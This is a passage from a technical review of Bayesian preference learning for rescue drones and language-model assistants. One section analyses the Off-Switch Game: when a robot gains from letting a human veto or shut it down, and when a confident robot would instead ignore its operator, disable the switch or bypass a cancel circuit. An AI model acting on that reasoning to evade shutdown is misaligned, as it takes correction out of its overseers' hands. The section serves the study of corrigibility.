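A system can also save effort by getting more from each answer. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a system that asks which of two driving styles a person prefers and also asks about the features behind the choice. The resulting driving matched users' preferences better. If a rescuer chooses cell B over a bare ridge, one extra tap could show whether they chose it for the trail or the water.

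#### MAPLE on road routes

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) combines comparisons with written instructions. A driver might ask for a safe, scenic route and say that time hardly matters. A language model turns this into a distribution over weights for ten properties of a route, such as safety, scenery and speed. MAPLE then updates the distribution using the driver's choices between pairs of routes. The experiments used simulated drivers, with instructions taken from 50 templates.

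After five comparisons, MAPLE predicted 85% to 88% of further choices, depending on the language model, while a method without language predicted 79%. MAPLE's routes were also closer to the best ones, with an excess cost of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 for the other method. The comparisons were random, so the improvement came from the language instructions, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

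A language model can also provide a harmful starting point. In a simulated household task, one small model misread some instructions so badly that the excess cost rose from 1.40 without language to 3.90.

When MAPLE chose its own questions, it first ranked them by how uncertain its predicted answers were. The simulated drivers could not answer if two routes were too similar on the properties they cared about most. They could answer 64% of all possible questions about routes, but only 43% of the most uncertain ones. A language model then screened the top-ranked questions using the drivers' earlier comments about difficulty, which raised the share to 58% and made the predictions more accurate.

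Mahmud and colleagues show that the screening works only if the share of answerable questions the language model recognises and the share of unanswerable ones it rejects add up to more than 1. On road routes, a small model failed this test with scores of 0.65 and 0.30, while a larger one passed with 0.72 and 0.62. In the household task, where users could answer only about a fifth of the top-ranked questions, screening added just two or three answers over 30 questions.

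Real people may also answer a question they find too hard instead of skipping it. Vats and colleagues cite an argument that active learning can tire teachers with difficult questions and frequent changes of subject. None of the rules above accounts for a change of subject unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

### Letting the user veto a plan

The drone can also propose a flight and wait for the operator to approve or cancel it. This is a question about a single action, and the value of asking it helps explain when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

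*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain how much an action is worth to them. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to press the off switch.

A rational human allows the action exactly when its value is positive, so proposing it is never worse than the other choices. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values. Suppose the drone can fly over cell B or do nothing. Flying is worth 1.63 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.77. A rational operator who can veto the flight will do so whenever its value is negative, which raises the average by 0.83 to 2.46.

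The gain occurs because the operator's decision depends on what the flight is worth. If a faulty radio cancelled half the flights at random, the average would fall to about 0.8, and the drone would do better to ignore the radio.

For a human who sometimes errs, and a robot with a Gaussian belief of mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

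Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. If the operator follows the logistic formula, the gain for cell B is 14.2 × 0.089 − 1.63 × 0.35, or 0.69.

#### When the gain disappears

The robot has less reason to defer as its uncertainty falls. In the table, the average value of a flight stays at 1.63 while the standard deviation decreases. The table also includes an operator who gives the wrong response 5% of the time, whatever the stakes.

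| Standard deviation | Gain if the operator never errs | Gain with 5% errors | Error rate at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77 (cell B) | 0.83 | 0.66 | 25% |
| 2.05 (cell A) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.0001 | −0.08 | under 0.01% |

A drone that had learned a lot about its operator would therefore do better, by its own estimate, to ignore them if they erred even occasionally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot with too much uncertainty would defer constantly and be of little use.

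Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it. This is reasonable if the car's certainty about what to do is justified.

The robot has much less reason to ask if its model is wrong. When an operator valued trail cells at 3 on ridges and −3 on the valley floor, software without a ridge feature put almost all its probability on every trail cell being worth close to 0 after 1,000 marks. It would estimate the value of a veto over a flight to one of these cells at about 0.025, but the true value is 1.5. Any appreciable penalty for waiting would then stop it from asking, and more marks would make this worse.

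Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would restore its reason to defer but make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its stated variance matched that of the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately, so the tests of calibration are relevant to whether people can correct the robot.

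Their model also makes the human's decision about the off switch the only source of evidence. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. For example, a drone could ignore the cancel button and keep reading the operator's marks.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's values from it. With a fully rational human, the robot never disables the switch. With a human whose rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but the proof doesn't show that uncertainty is enough. The model also assumes that both sides know the prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice, and covers only one exchange.

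A designer can make the cancel button work independently of this calculation. On a rescue drone, a separate circuit can cut the flight short regardless of how valuable the software estimates the veto to be. The game matters more for machines capable enough to bypass such a circuit, because it shows when they would calculate a better expected outcome from doing so.

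## Inferring the preferences of a new user of a language-model assistant

Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight rarely says how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. The assistant can infer this from their choices by the same steps that turn marks into a search map, with flights in place of cells, and price and duration in place of closeness to a trail or a stream. A new user has made no choices yet, so the assistant's first estimate depends entirely on the prior.

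### Guessing which flight someone wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this problem small enough for exact inference. Each simulated user has hidden weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and always takes the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. After every round, as a test, it also chooses from each of 100 new sets of three flights without receiving feedback.

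Their standard is a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probability on all 624 users. After each choice, it gives a probability of zero to every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the rest. It then recommends the flight that scores highest under the average weights. It picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. (Using the average weights maximises expected reward, while the test counts correct picks, so a slightly higher score may be possible.)

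The Bayesian Assistant's equal starting probabilities don't reflect the fact that few real travellers want to pay more. If a user picks a fast, expensive flight over a slow, cheap one, and the two differ by equal amounts on the task's scales, the assistant then assigns the same probability to the user liking high fares as to the user liking short flights.

The researchers tested eight language models from 2024 and early 2025. After five rounds, the models scored between 37% and 58%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Five of the eight improved by three percentage points or less between the first round and the last. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. The models did not improve meaningfully when they were asked to reason step by step, given the flights in plain numbers, or given 30 rounds instead of five. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*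 notes that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

The models had inferred more about the user's preferences than their recommendations suggested. Qiu and colleagues also asked them to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then used a separate program to turn the ratings into a recommendation. The untrained models generally did better this way than when they chose a flight directly, and the two methods gave the same recommendation less than half the time.

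### Training on educated guesses

The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on two versions of a set of 6,240 simulated conversations. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have recommended, even when that was wrong. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on the true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
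|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model learns better from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the user's true choices. In the first round nobody could know which flight the user wants, so training on the true choice rewards an answer that the evidence does not support. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on what the user has done so far, and a model can learn that relationship.

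The training also helped the models with tasks it did not include. On hotel recommendations, Gemma scored 66% after training on the guesses, 53% after training on the true choices and 37% without training. For real products from a shopping site, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. Every method did worse with them than with simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted what they had said they wanted. The untrained models did well from the first round, since most people like cheap flights, but did not improve over later rounds.

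With these people, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses outperformed the Bayesian Assistant itself. The researchers take this as a sign that language models handle noise better. But the Bayesian Assistant was easy to beat here, because its prior gave a liking for high fares the same probability as a liking for low ones, and a single choice inconsistent with a person's true weights permanently ruled those weights out. A realistic prior and an allowance for mistaken choices, like RINAO's accuracy parameter, would probably have narrowed or closed the gap.

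### Whether the trained model's updates are Bayesian

A model can make good recommendations without representing anything like a probability distribution. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the two trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires. This isn't true of language models in general, whose predictions are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt, according to *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review.

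The researchers next fitted linear formulas, called probes, to estimate the Bayesian Assistant's distribution over each weight from the model's internal activity. The probes worked from the middle layers onwards and were more accurate for the version trained on guesses.

A model can contain information about a user's preferences that doesn't affect its recommendations. To test whether the information had an effect, Tsvilodub and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity towards the average pattern for users with one strong preference, such as for long flights. If the model uses this information, its recommendation should change when the Bayesian Assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changes its recommendation would score 50%. The version trained on guesses scored 77%, and the other version scored 52%.

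The researchers also fed the beliefs that the probes recovered into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose from 84% to 86% for the version trained on guesses, and from 69% to 78% for the other. The first version therefore uses almost everything it has inferred about the user, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from inaccurate inferences.

The model does not seem to keep a running posterior, though. Agreement fell to 56% when the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model had to carry a belief forward from round to round, and to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once.

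Tsvilodub and colleagues also find the trained models too decisive. The version trained on guesses gave its recommended flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the Bayesian Assistant. But the 0.46 depends on how the researchers convert expected rewards into probabilities, and it is far below the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy of 81%. In the earlier study, the version trained on guesses was correct 76% of the time, so 0.74 looks about right. The version trained on true choices gave its recommendations an average probability of 0.72 but was correct only 61% of the time, which looks overconfident. These are averages, so a planner that relies on the probabilities would still need a calibration test.

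These findings concern small models on one highly structured task, and the researchers don't know whether they hold for larger models or less structured tasks.

### Five questions and a population of earlier users

An assistant that writes answers has no list of four features to work from. In an example from Bose and colleagues, a physical therapist and a patient both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain instructions, but neither says so. Asking users what they want does not always help. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of language models' attempts to find out preferences led to worse answers than a generic reply.

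The CAPE method uses earlier users' complete profiles to learn which preferences go together. In one version, each user belongs to a hidden type. Suppose 30% of users are clinicians and 70% are patients, and that 90% of clinicians and 20% of patients want technical detail. If a new user asks for technical detail, the probability that they are a clinician rises from 30% to 66%. If 80% of clinicians and 10% of patients also want references to studies, the probability that this user wants them rises from 31% to 56%, even though no one has asked them about references.

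The other version, which the main tests used, predicts each preference with Bayesian linear regression on the answers so far. CAPE picks each question by how uncertain its answer is or by how much the answer would reveal about the user as a whole. Neither rule accounts for the value of information, so CAPE can ask about a preference that would not change the reply.

The tests covered 400 problems in four subjects, with 50 simulated users for each. The software could ask about 15 possible preferences, and a user typically cared about two to four of them. After five questions, it passed a predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which wrote the reply. A GPT-4.1 judge then scored the reply against the user's true profile. On the scale in the table, a generic reply scores 0 and a reply written with the full profile scores 100.

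| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Questioning learned by trial and error | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |

The second row is a point estimate that is the same for every user with the same problem, and it provides most of the possible gain. Asking a user five questions adds only four to six points. The third method, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, scored below the average profile in three subjects. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

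Knowing which preferences go together mattered more than choosing questions well. Without those correlations, CAPE's answers barely improved on the average profile, however many questions it asked. With them, asking random questions closed 21% of the gap between the average profile and the full one. Choosing the questions raised that to 24% and saved about one question per user. The simulated users gave short, consistent answers, so the study did not test how CAPE handles the contradictions in real people's answers.

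### A prior written by a language model

A new service has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model to estimate a user's preferences. They ask it for trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, rather than for weights, which have no natural units. If the answer is 30, a minute is worth half a franc, so a minute of travel gets half the weight of a franc of cost. These weights become the mean of a Gaussian prior, which the software updates as the user makes choices.

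The method uses real people's choices from six surveys and one record of London trips, with 100 test users in each. The table shows how accurate the predictions are before a user has made any choices. The language model also received basic facts about the user, such as age and income.

| Data | Uninformed prior | Language-model prior | Prior fitted to earlier users | Accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior once the user starts choosing |
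|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | Lasts |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | Gone after one choice |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | Lasts |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | Falls to 1–3 points |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | Gone after one choice |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | Gone after one choice |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | Lasts |

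Where the accuracy advantage lasted, it had shrunk to between two and four points by the end. In London, one choice may have been enough because people who drive once usually drive again. The language-model prior still had the better log score on the three datasets where its accuracy advantage had disappeared.

The two largest gains in the table are partly due to a weak baseline. On the Swiss and London data, the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing, because averaging over weights centred on zero favours options with extreme features.

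Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many earlier users a designer would need to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. By log score, the number was between about six and 40, depending on the dataset. By accuracy, it was about six at most, except on the beer dataset, where it was about 65. Most of the value of the language model's prior came from the model's knowledge of the task. On four of the seven datasets, leaving out the facts about the user gave slightly higher accuracy.

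The language model was much worse at estimating its own uncertainty. The researchers prompted it for a plausible range for each trade-off, but had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before choices could update the prior at a reasonable speed. They eventually used only its best guesses and gave every weight a standard deviation of 1, a value they had tuned on other users from the Swiss survey.

The explicit update was still useful. When the same language model received the user's earlier choices in its prompt and predicted the next choice directly, it was never significantly better than the Bayesian method and was up to 18 points less accurate.

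### Matching a user to shared styles

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also use earlier users, but they start from a new user's choices between pairs of answers. A neural network turns each choice into a Gaussian in an abstract space of tastes. The method combines these Gaussians by giving more weight to the less uncertain ones:

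mean = Σ(meanᵢ / varianceᵢ) / Σ(1 / varianceᵢ)  and  variance = 1 / Σ(1 / varianceᵢ)

If one choice has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the combined distribution for the user has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8.

The method also learns a small set of styles, such as concise or formal, that it uses for all users. Each style has a Gaussian in the same space and its own reward function. A style counts more in the user's reward when its Gaussian is closer to the user's in mean and spread. During training, a comparison has less influence when the reward functions of the styles that might fit the user give conflicting results for it.

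The researchers tested the method on artificial users, on people's choices between summaries, and on PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models. For users not in the training data, it predicted 95.1% of choices in the most varied artificial population, while a single reward function shared by everyone predicted 90.5%. The corresponding figures were 62.4% and 60.4% on the summaries, and 61.6% and 60.2% on PRISM. In the most varied artificial population, all four earlier methods of personalising rewards did worse for new users than the shared reward function, so personalising from little data can make predictions less accurate.

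Accounting for uncertainty seems to have helped. When Lee and colleagues removed the step that reduces the influence of ambiguous comparisons, accuracy on PRISM across all users fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below that of the shared reward. Compared with the shared reward, the full method cut the average gap between stated and actual accuracy on PRISM from 0.084 to 0.027, but the gap rose slightly on the larger set of summaries.

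A weakness of the formula for combining choices is that the variance does not depend on whether the choices agree. Two choices at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, give a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, as two choices at 0 would. A user who wants formal answers at work and casual ones at home could therefore look like someone who reliably wants something in between. The network can correct for this only if it recognises each choice as ambiguous by itself. The method also produces only one set of weights on the styles, so a cautious planner could not use it to look up the worst cases.

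### One user's taste and disagreement among users

Suppose 500 of an assistant's first 1,000 users preferred brief answers and 500 preferred detailed ones. The software can estimate the share of users who want brief answers precisely, at 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.016, but it should still assign about equal probability to user 1,001 wanting brief or detailed answers. Asking that user one question might reveal the preference, while data from another thousand users would not. A designer who mistakes a precise estimate of the share for certainty about the new user will see no reason to ask.

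A single reward function trained on everyone's choices can hide disagreement between users. Lee and colleagues point out that if one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, the shared reward gives both answers about the same value. It then predicts about a 50% chance that a new user will prefer the formal answer, just as it would if nobody cared about formality.

A single probability cannot distinguish an unknown preference from one known to be evenly divided, but a second number can help. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that one answer is preferable to another. The mean describes how the preference divides, and the concentration describes how much evidence supports that mean. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but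 the first has a standard deviation of 0.29 and represents an unknown preference, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.05 and represents a preference known to be evenly divided.

The model learns the preferences of a user or group from examples in its prompt, without retraining. On a standard test, more examples raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 70.8%. When some of the examples about moral dilemmas were reversed, its predictions matched the new mix of original and reversed examples more closely than a language-model judge's did.

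The concentration is a rough measure of evidence. In the researchers' analysis, its ideal value for a training pair is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ is a setting the designer chooses, so it grows with N even if few of the examples are relevant to the pair. The distribution also doesn't record whose examples they are. Fifty examples from one person can produce the same output as one example from each of fifty people, although the first set describes an individual's changeable taste and the second a divided group.

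If the assistant is writing for one person, it can find out which answer they want. If fifty people will read the same report, finding out what each of them wants doesn't remove their disagreement. Someone still has to decide how much each reader's preference counts, and more evidence about those preferences can't settle that.

### A user summarised in one sentence

A language model can also output a written description of the user's likely preference. Xu, Yang and colleagues test this with simulated household robots in *Inferring the Unspoken*. The model receives three past episodes of a person's behaviour and a vague new instruction, such as "prepare an apple". It outputs a sentence stating the single most probable preference, perhaps that the person washes fruit before eating it, and then generates a plan from that sentence. The sentence is a MAP estimate given without its probability.

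Their benchmark contains 290 preferences. The main tests covered rules about where things go and the order of tasks. The researchers scored each plan by the number of actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the correct one. When GPT-5.5 planned directly from a written log of the episodes, its plans needed an average of 14.0 edits. The average fell to 7.5 when the model stated the preference before planning, and to 5.0 when it was given the true preference.

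GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time with the three episodes and 50% without them. Common sense was nearly enough for rules about where things go, which the model named correctly 82% of the time without the episodes and 92% with them. For preferences about the order of tasks, the episodes raised accuracy from 19% to 78%.

A sentence describing the user's preferences has practical advantages over a list of weights. The user can read and correct it, it leaves out details of the room where the behaviour took place, and it can express preferences for which nobody has defined a feature. But like any point estimate, it also leaves out the alternatives, so nothing prompts the planner to ask which one the user wants.

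The model could list several guesses about the user's preferences with their probabilities, though the *Agentic-Priors* results suggest that those probabilities would need checking before use. Xu and colleagues showed that planning from a stated guess works better than planning directly from the episodes, but they did not test how much it would help to keep the alternatives and their probabilities.

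## Comparing the distribution with point-estimate reward learning

To measure what a distribution contributes, a researcher has to compare two systems that differ only in whether they keep the alternatives and their probabilities. For a rescue drone, both systems should receive the same marks, use the same features and planner, and get the same amount of tuning. They should also share a prior, since a point estimate can use one too. The simplest fair baseline for RINAO is its own MAP estimate without the covariance matrix.

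The comparison can measure the wrong thing if the methods differ in anything besides whether they keep a distribution. For example, when an operator cares about ridges, a method with a ridge feature will beat one without it, regardless of which one keeps a distribution.

Some fair comparisons will also show almost no difference. A planner that maximises expected return and does not account for future input needs only the posterior mean, so a distribution can help it only where the mean differs from the MAP estimate. The benefits can be larger only if the system guards against bad cases, chooses which questions to ask or updates its beliefs as evidence arrives.

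### What point-estimate methods do with few data

#### Maximum-margin IRL

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that later served as RINAO's baseline. They describe a policy by its discounted feature totals μ. With a linear reward, the difference in value between a policy π and the expert E has a simple limit:

|wᵀμ(π) − wᵀμ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖

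A policy that nearly matches the expert's totals therefore earns nearly the same reward, whatever the expert's weights are. To find one, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the feature totals of every policy found so far, starting with an arbitrary one.
2. Find the weights, with ‖w‖ at most 1, under which the expert beats all these policies by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
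4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose an operator's demonstrated flight has totals of 6 for trails and 2 for streams, and the drone's first policy has totals of 2 and 2. The demonstration outscores this policy by the largest margin when the weights are 1 on trails and 0 on streams. The best policy for those weights has totals of 7 and 1. The demonstration must now outscore both policies, and the smaller of the two margins is largest when the weights are 0.20 on trails and 0.98 on streams.

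The weights have shifted from trails to streams although the demonstration hasn't changed. The new weights only show how the expert differs from the policies found so far. Using the first policy 23% of the time and the second 77% gives totals of 5.8 and 1.2, fairly close to the expert's. But neither set of weights reliably describes what the operator wants.

Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward function and that they guarantee only its performance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats the warning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method as a way to avoid recovering the true weights. That is enough for a robot repeating a demonstrated task, but a rescuer who needs a map of values also needs the weights.

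With few demonstrations, the expert's totals are themselves uncertain. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations is enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε the permitted loss, γ the discount and δ the permitted chance of failure. With seven features and a discount of 0.95, guaranteeing a 90% chance of coming within 10% of the largest possible return takes about 6,900 flights. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer flights are often enough. But a user can't tell from the algorithm's output whether a given small number of flights was enough.

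The result also depends on how the features are scaled. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the performance guarantee holds only if the features' scaling matches the true scaling. If a designer multiplies the stream feature by ten, the algorithm will put much more weight on matching streams than on matching trails.

#### Maximum-entropy IRL

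Many different policies can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over routes that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as random as possible. When each move has only one possible outcome, this gives

P(route) = exp(wᵀf) / Z

where f contains the route's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Boltzmann model of a demonstrated route with β = 1. Although it contains probabilities, the method is a point estimate. The distribution covers the routes a person might take, and the weights w are a single best fit.

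Suppose two operators repeatedly choose between a trail route and a stream route that are otherwise equal. The first takes the trail on two flights out of three, and the second takes it on 200 out of 300. Both get the same point estimate of their preference for trails, log 2, or 0.69. If every probability of taking the trail was equally likely beforehand, there is a 31% chance that the first operator prefers streams, but a negligible chance that the second does.

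If the operator takes the trail on all three flights, the best-fitting weight is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues recommend a penalty on large weights to allow for error in small samples, which turns the result into a MAP estimate.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used plenty of data in its main test. It fitted one set of weights to about 1,850 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features of each route, such as road type and turns. On 7,403 test trips, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3% for a related maximum-margin method and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route.

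They also tested the choice model that Ramachandran and Amir had used for Bayesian IRL, again with a single set of weights, and it matched 77.3%. That model scores each turn by the best route that follows it. If one of three equally good routes splits off at the first junction and the other two separate later, the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while maximum entropy gives each a third. The better result therefore came from a different likelihood, not from a posterior over the weights.

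#### IQ-Learn

*IQ-Learn* (2021) fits a single set of Q-values and derives a policy and a reward function from them. It beat earlier methods when expert data were very sparse, so a point estimate can perform well with few demonstrations.

The rewards it recovers depend on how the environment responds to actions, so they are hard to reuse in other environments. If an operator demonstrates flights in a strong west wind, an apparent preference for the sheltered side of a ridge may be partly an effect of the wind.

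### Ten rescuers and a maximum-margin baseline

Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with maximum-margin IRL in a study of ten public-safety experts, aged 22 to 79, who had a median of 13.5 years' experience. All had either a drone pilot's licence or training in managing searches. The scenario was the overdue backpacker, with a search area of about 39 square kilometres in the Colorado mountains. Each expert had to direct a quick first sweep of the southern valley.

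The experts first entered marks, areas, directions and priorities on a tablet until they were satisfied with RINAO's map. They then answered questions about what mattered to them and drew routes from four launch sites. The baseline learned from the drawn routes, using the same map features as RINAO, including those the experts had created by sketching areas. Its final weights were an average over the four launch sites.

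The study used five measures of how well each method matched the expert. The first four come from earlier work by Sanneman and Shah:

- **Free response.** The expert lists and ranks the features that mattered. The score is the number of features and pairwise rankings that the expert and the software share, divided by the number that appear in either list. If the expert lists trails above streams and the software lists trails, streams and woods in that order, they share three items out of six and the score is 0.5.
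- **Feature ranking.** The score works in the same way, but the expert chooses from RINAO's features.
- **Best demonstration.** The expert draws an ideal route from each launch site. The score is its value on the inferred map divided by the value of the planner's own route.
- **Preference elicitation.** The expert compares 12 pairs of prepared routes, and the score is how often the software agrees.
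- **Location error.** The expert rates 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit), and the score measures the software's error.

| Measure | Ideal | RINAO | Maximum-margin IRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Feature ranking | 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Best demonstration | 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Preference elicitation | 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
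| Location error | 0 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

RINAO had the better average on all five, but three of the differences were not significant at the 0.05 level. In free response, the averages differed by only 0.01, but the difference was consistent. With ten people, a p-value that low means that at most two can have gone against the trend. On preference elicitation, neither method clearly beat chance, since a coin toss would agree with a decisive expert about half the time.

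RINAO's inference took 1.74 seconds on average, compared with 13.97 seconds for the baseline, and used about 1.6% as many input points. The experts, most of whom had practiced for less than an hour, gave the interface an average usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 is considered average.

#### What else differed

The two methods received different kinds of evidence. A mark directly identifies an interesting place, while a drawn route also includes cells the drone must cross on the way. One expert said it was hard to choose a single flight path. RINAO could also use stated priorities, whereas the baseline has no prior to encode them in. An expert who selected "trails" as a priority had already given RINAO part of the answer to the questions about which features mattered.

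The order of the study may also have helped RINAO. Experts could revise their marks after seeing the map those marks produced, but nobody had the same chance to improve the baseline's map. Some experts noticed streams and other water channels only because RINAO's map highlighted them. They answered the questions about their preferences afterwards, so the map may have influenced the preferences it was supposed to match.

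RINAO saves time because it does no planning during inference, whereas maximum-margin IRL has to plan new flights repeatedly while it learns. The 1.6% figure for data compares numbers of points, which is a poor measure of the operator's effort because a person can draw a route in a few strokes that the software stores as dozens of points.

The first four measures also can't show any benefit from RINAO's variances, because they depend only on its estimated weights. In the Laplace approximation, the mean of the weights is the MAP estimate. RINAO without its covariance matrix would produce the same map and get the same four scores.

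#### Dividing by the variance

Only the location error uses the variance:

error = Σ (estimated rating − expert's rating)² / variance

Ray and colleagues divide each method's errors by that method's own variance, so a larger variance lowers the score for the same errors. A rating that is wrong by one step adds 0.062 to the score if the variance is 16 and 0.025 if it is 40. The two average scores in the table are also 0.062 and 0.025, so a difference in variance could produce the whole result even if both methods made the same errors.

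The scale of the weights also affects the error. The software converts its values to ratings by dividing the map into quartiles, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ratings unchanged but makes the variance 100 times larger and the error 100 times smaller. The baseline's variance comes from its inferred weights, apparently from how much they differed between the four launch sites, and there is no reason to expect it to be on the same scale as RINAO's.

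A fairer score, such as the log score, would penalise unnecessary uncertainty, because a wide distribution gives the correct answer a lower probability than a narrow one when the estimate is good. Publishing the squared errors before the division would also help.

The study is still useful evidence about the interface. Experts could direct the software about as well with marks and a few instructions as by drawing routes, and they got an answer in under two seconds. But the study does not isolate the benefit of keeping a distribution.

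### Five rescuers and simulated searches

In 2024, Ray and colleagues tested RINAO's predecessor on a more practical problem. They asked five professional rescuers how they would search for a missing fisherman, and collected their marks and instructions on a paper map. They then simulated 400 searches for each rescuer, 100 from each of four starting points, on a map of 44 by 59 cells. A search-and-rescue expert had specified where the fisherman was likely to be.

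The baseline was the automated flight modes rescue teams currently use. In these modes, the simulated drone visited the rescuer's waypoints by the shortest path, swept the sketched areas in parallel lines, and then swept the rest of the map. The table gives the share of searches in which the drone found the fisherman before its battery ran out.

| Rescuer | Inferred map and search planner | Current practice | Difference in percentage points |
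|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.3% | 54.8% | 20.5 |
| 2 | 54.5% | 23.3% | 31.2 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 46.3% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 44.3% | 25.5% | 18.8 |
| 5 | 51.0% | 45.8% | 5.2 |
| Average | 57.6% | 39.1% | 18.5 |

Ray and colleagues report "18% more" finds, meaning 18 percentage points. The new system found the fisherman 47% more often than current practice did. It did better with each of the five rescuers' inputs, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the two approaches were equally good.

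This result is encouraging for the complete system, but the two drones differed in almost every way. The new one used geographic data, priorities and places to avoid, and it updated the probabilities of where the fisherman might be as it flew, while the other followed a fixed pattern. The new planner used only the mean of the operator's map, so none of the extra finds came from the map's variance. Running the same planner on a map with no operator preferences would show how much the inference contributed.

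The study also reports that the new system earned 15 times more reward per step than the fixed pattern. But the reward comes largely from the map that the new system inferred and planned for, and the fixed pattern was not designed to maximise it.

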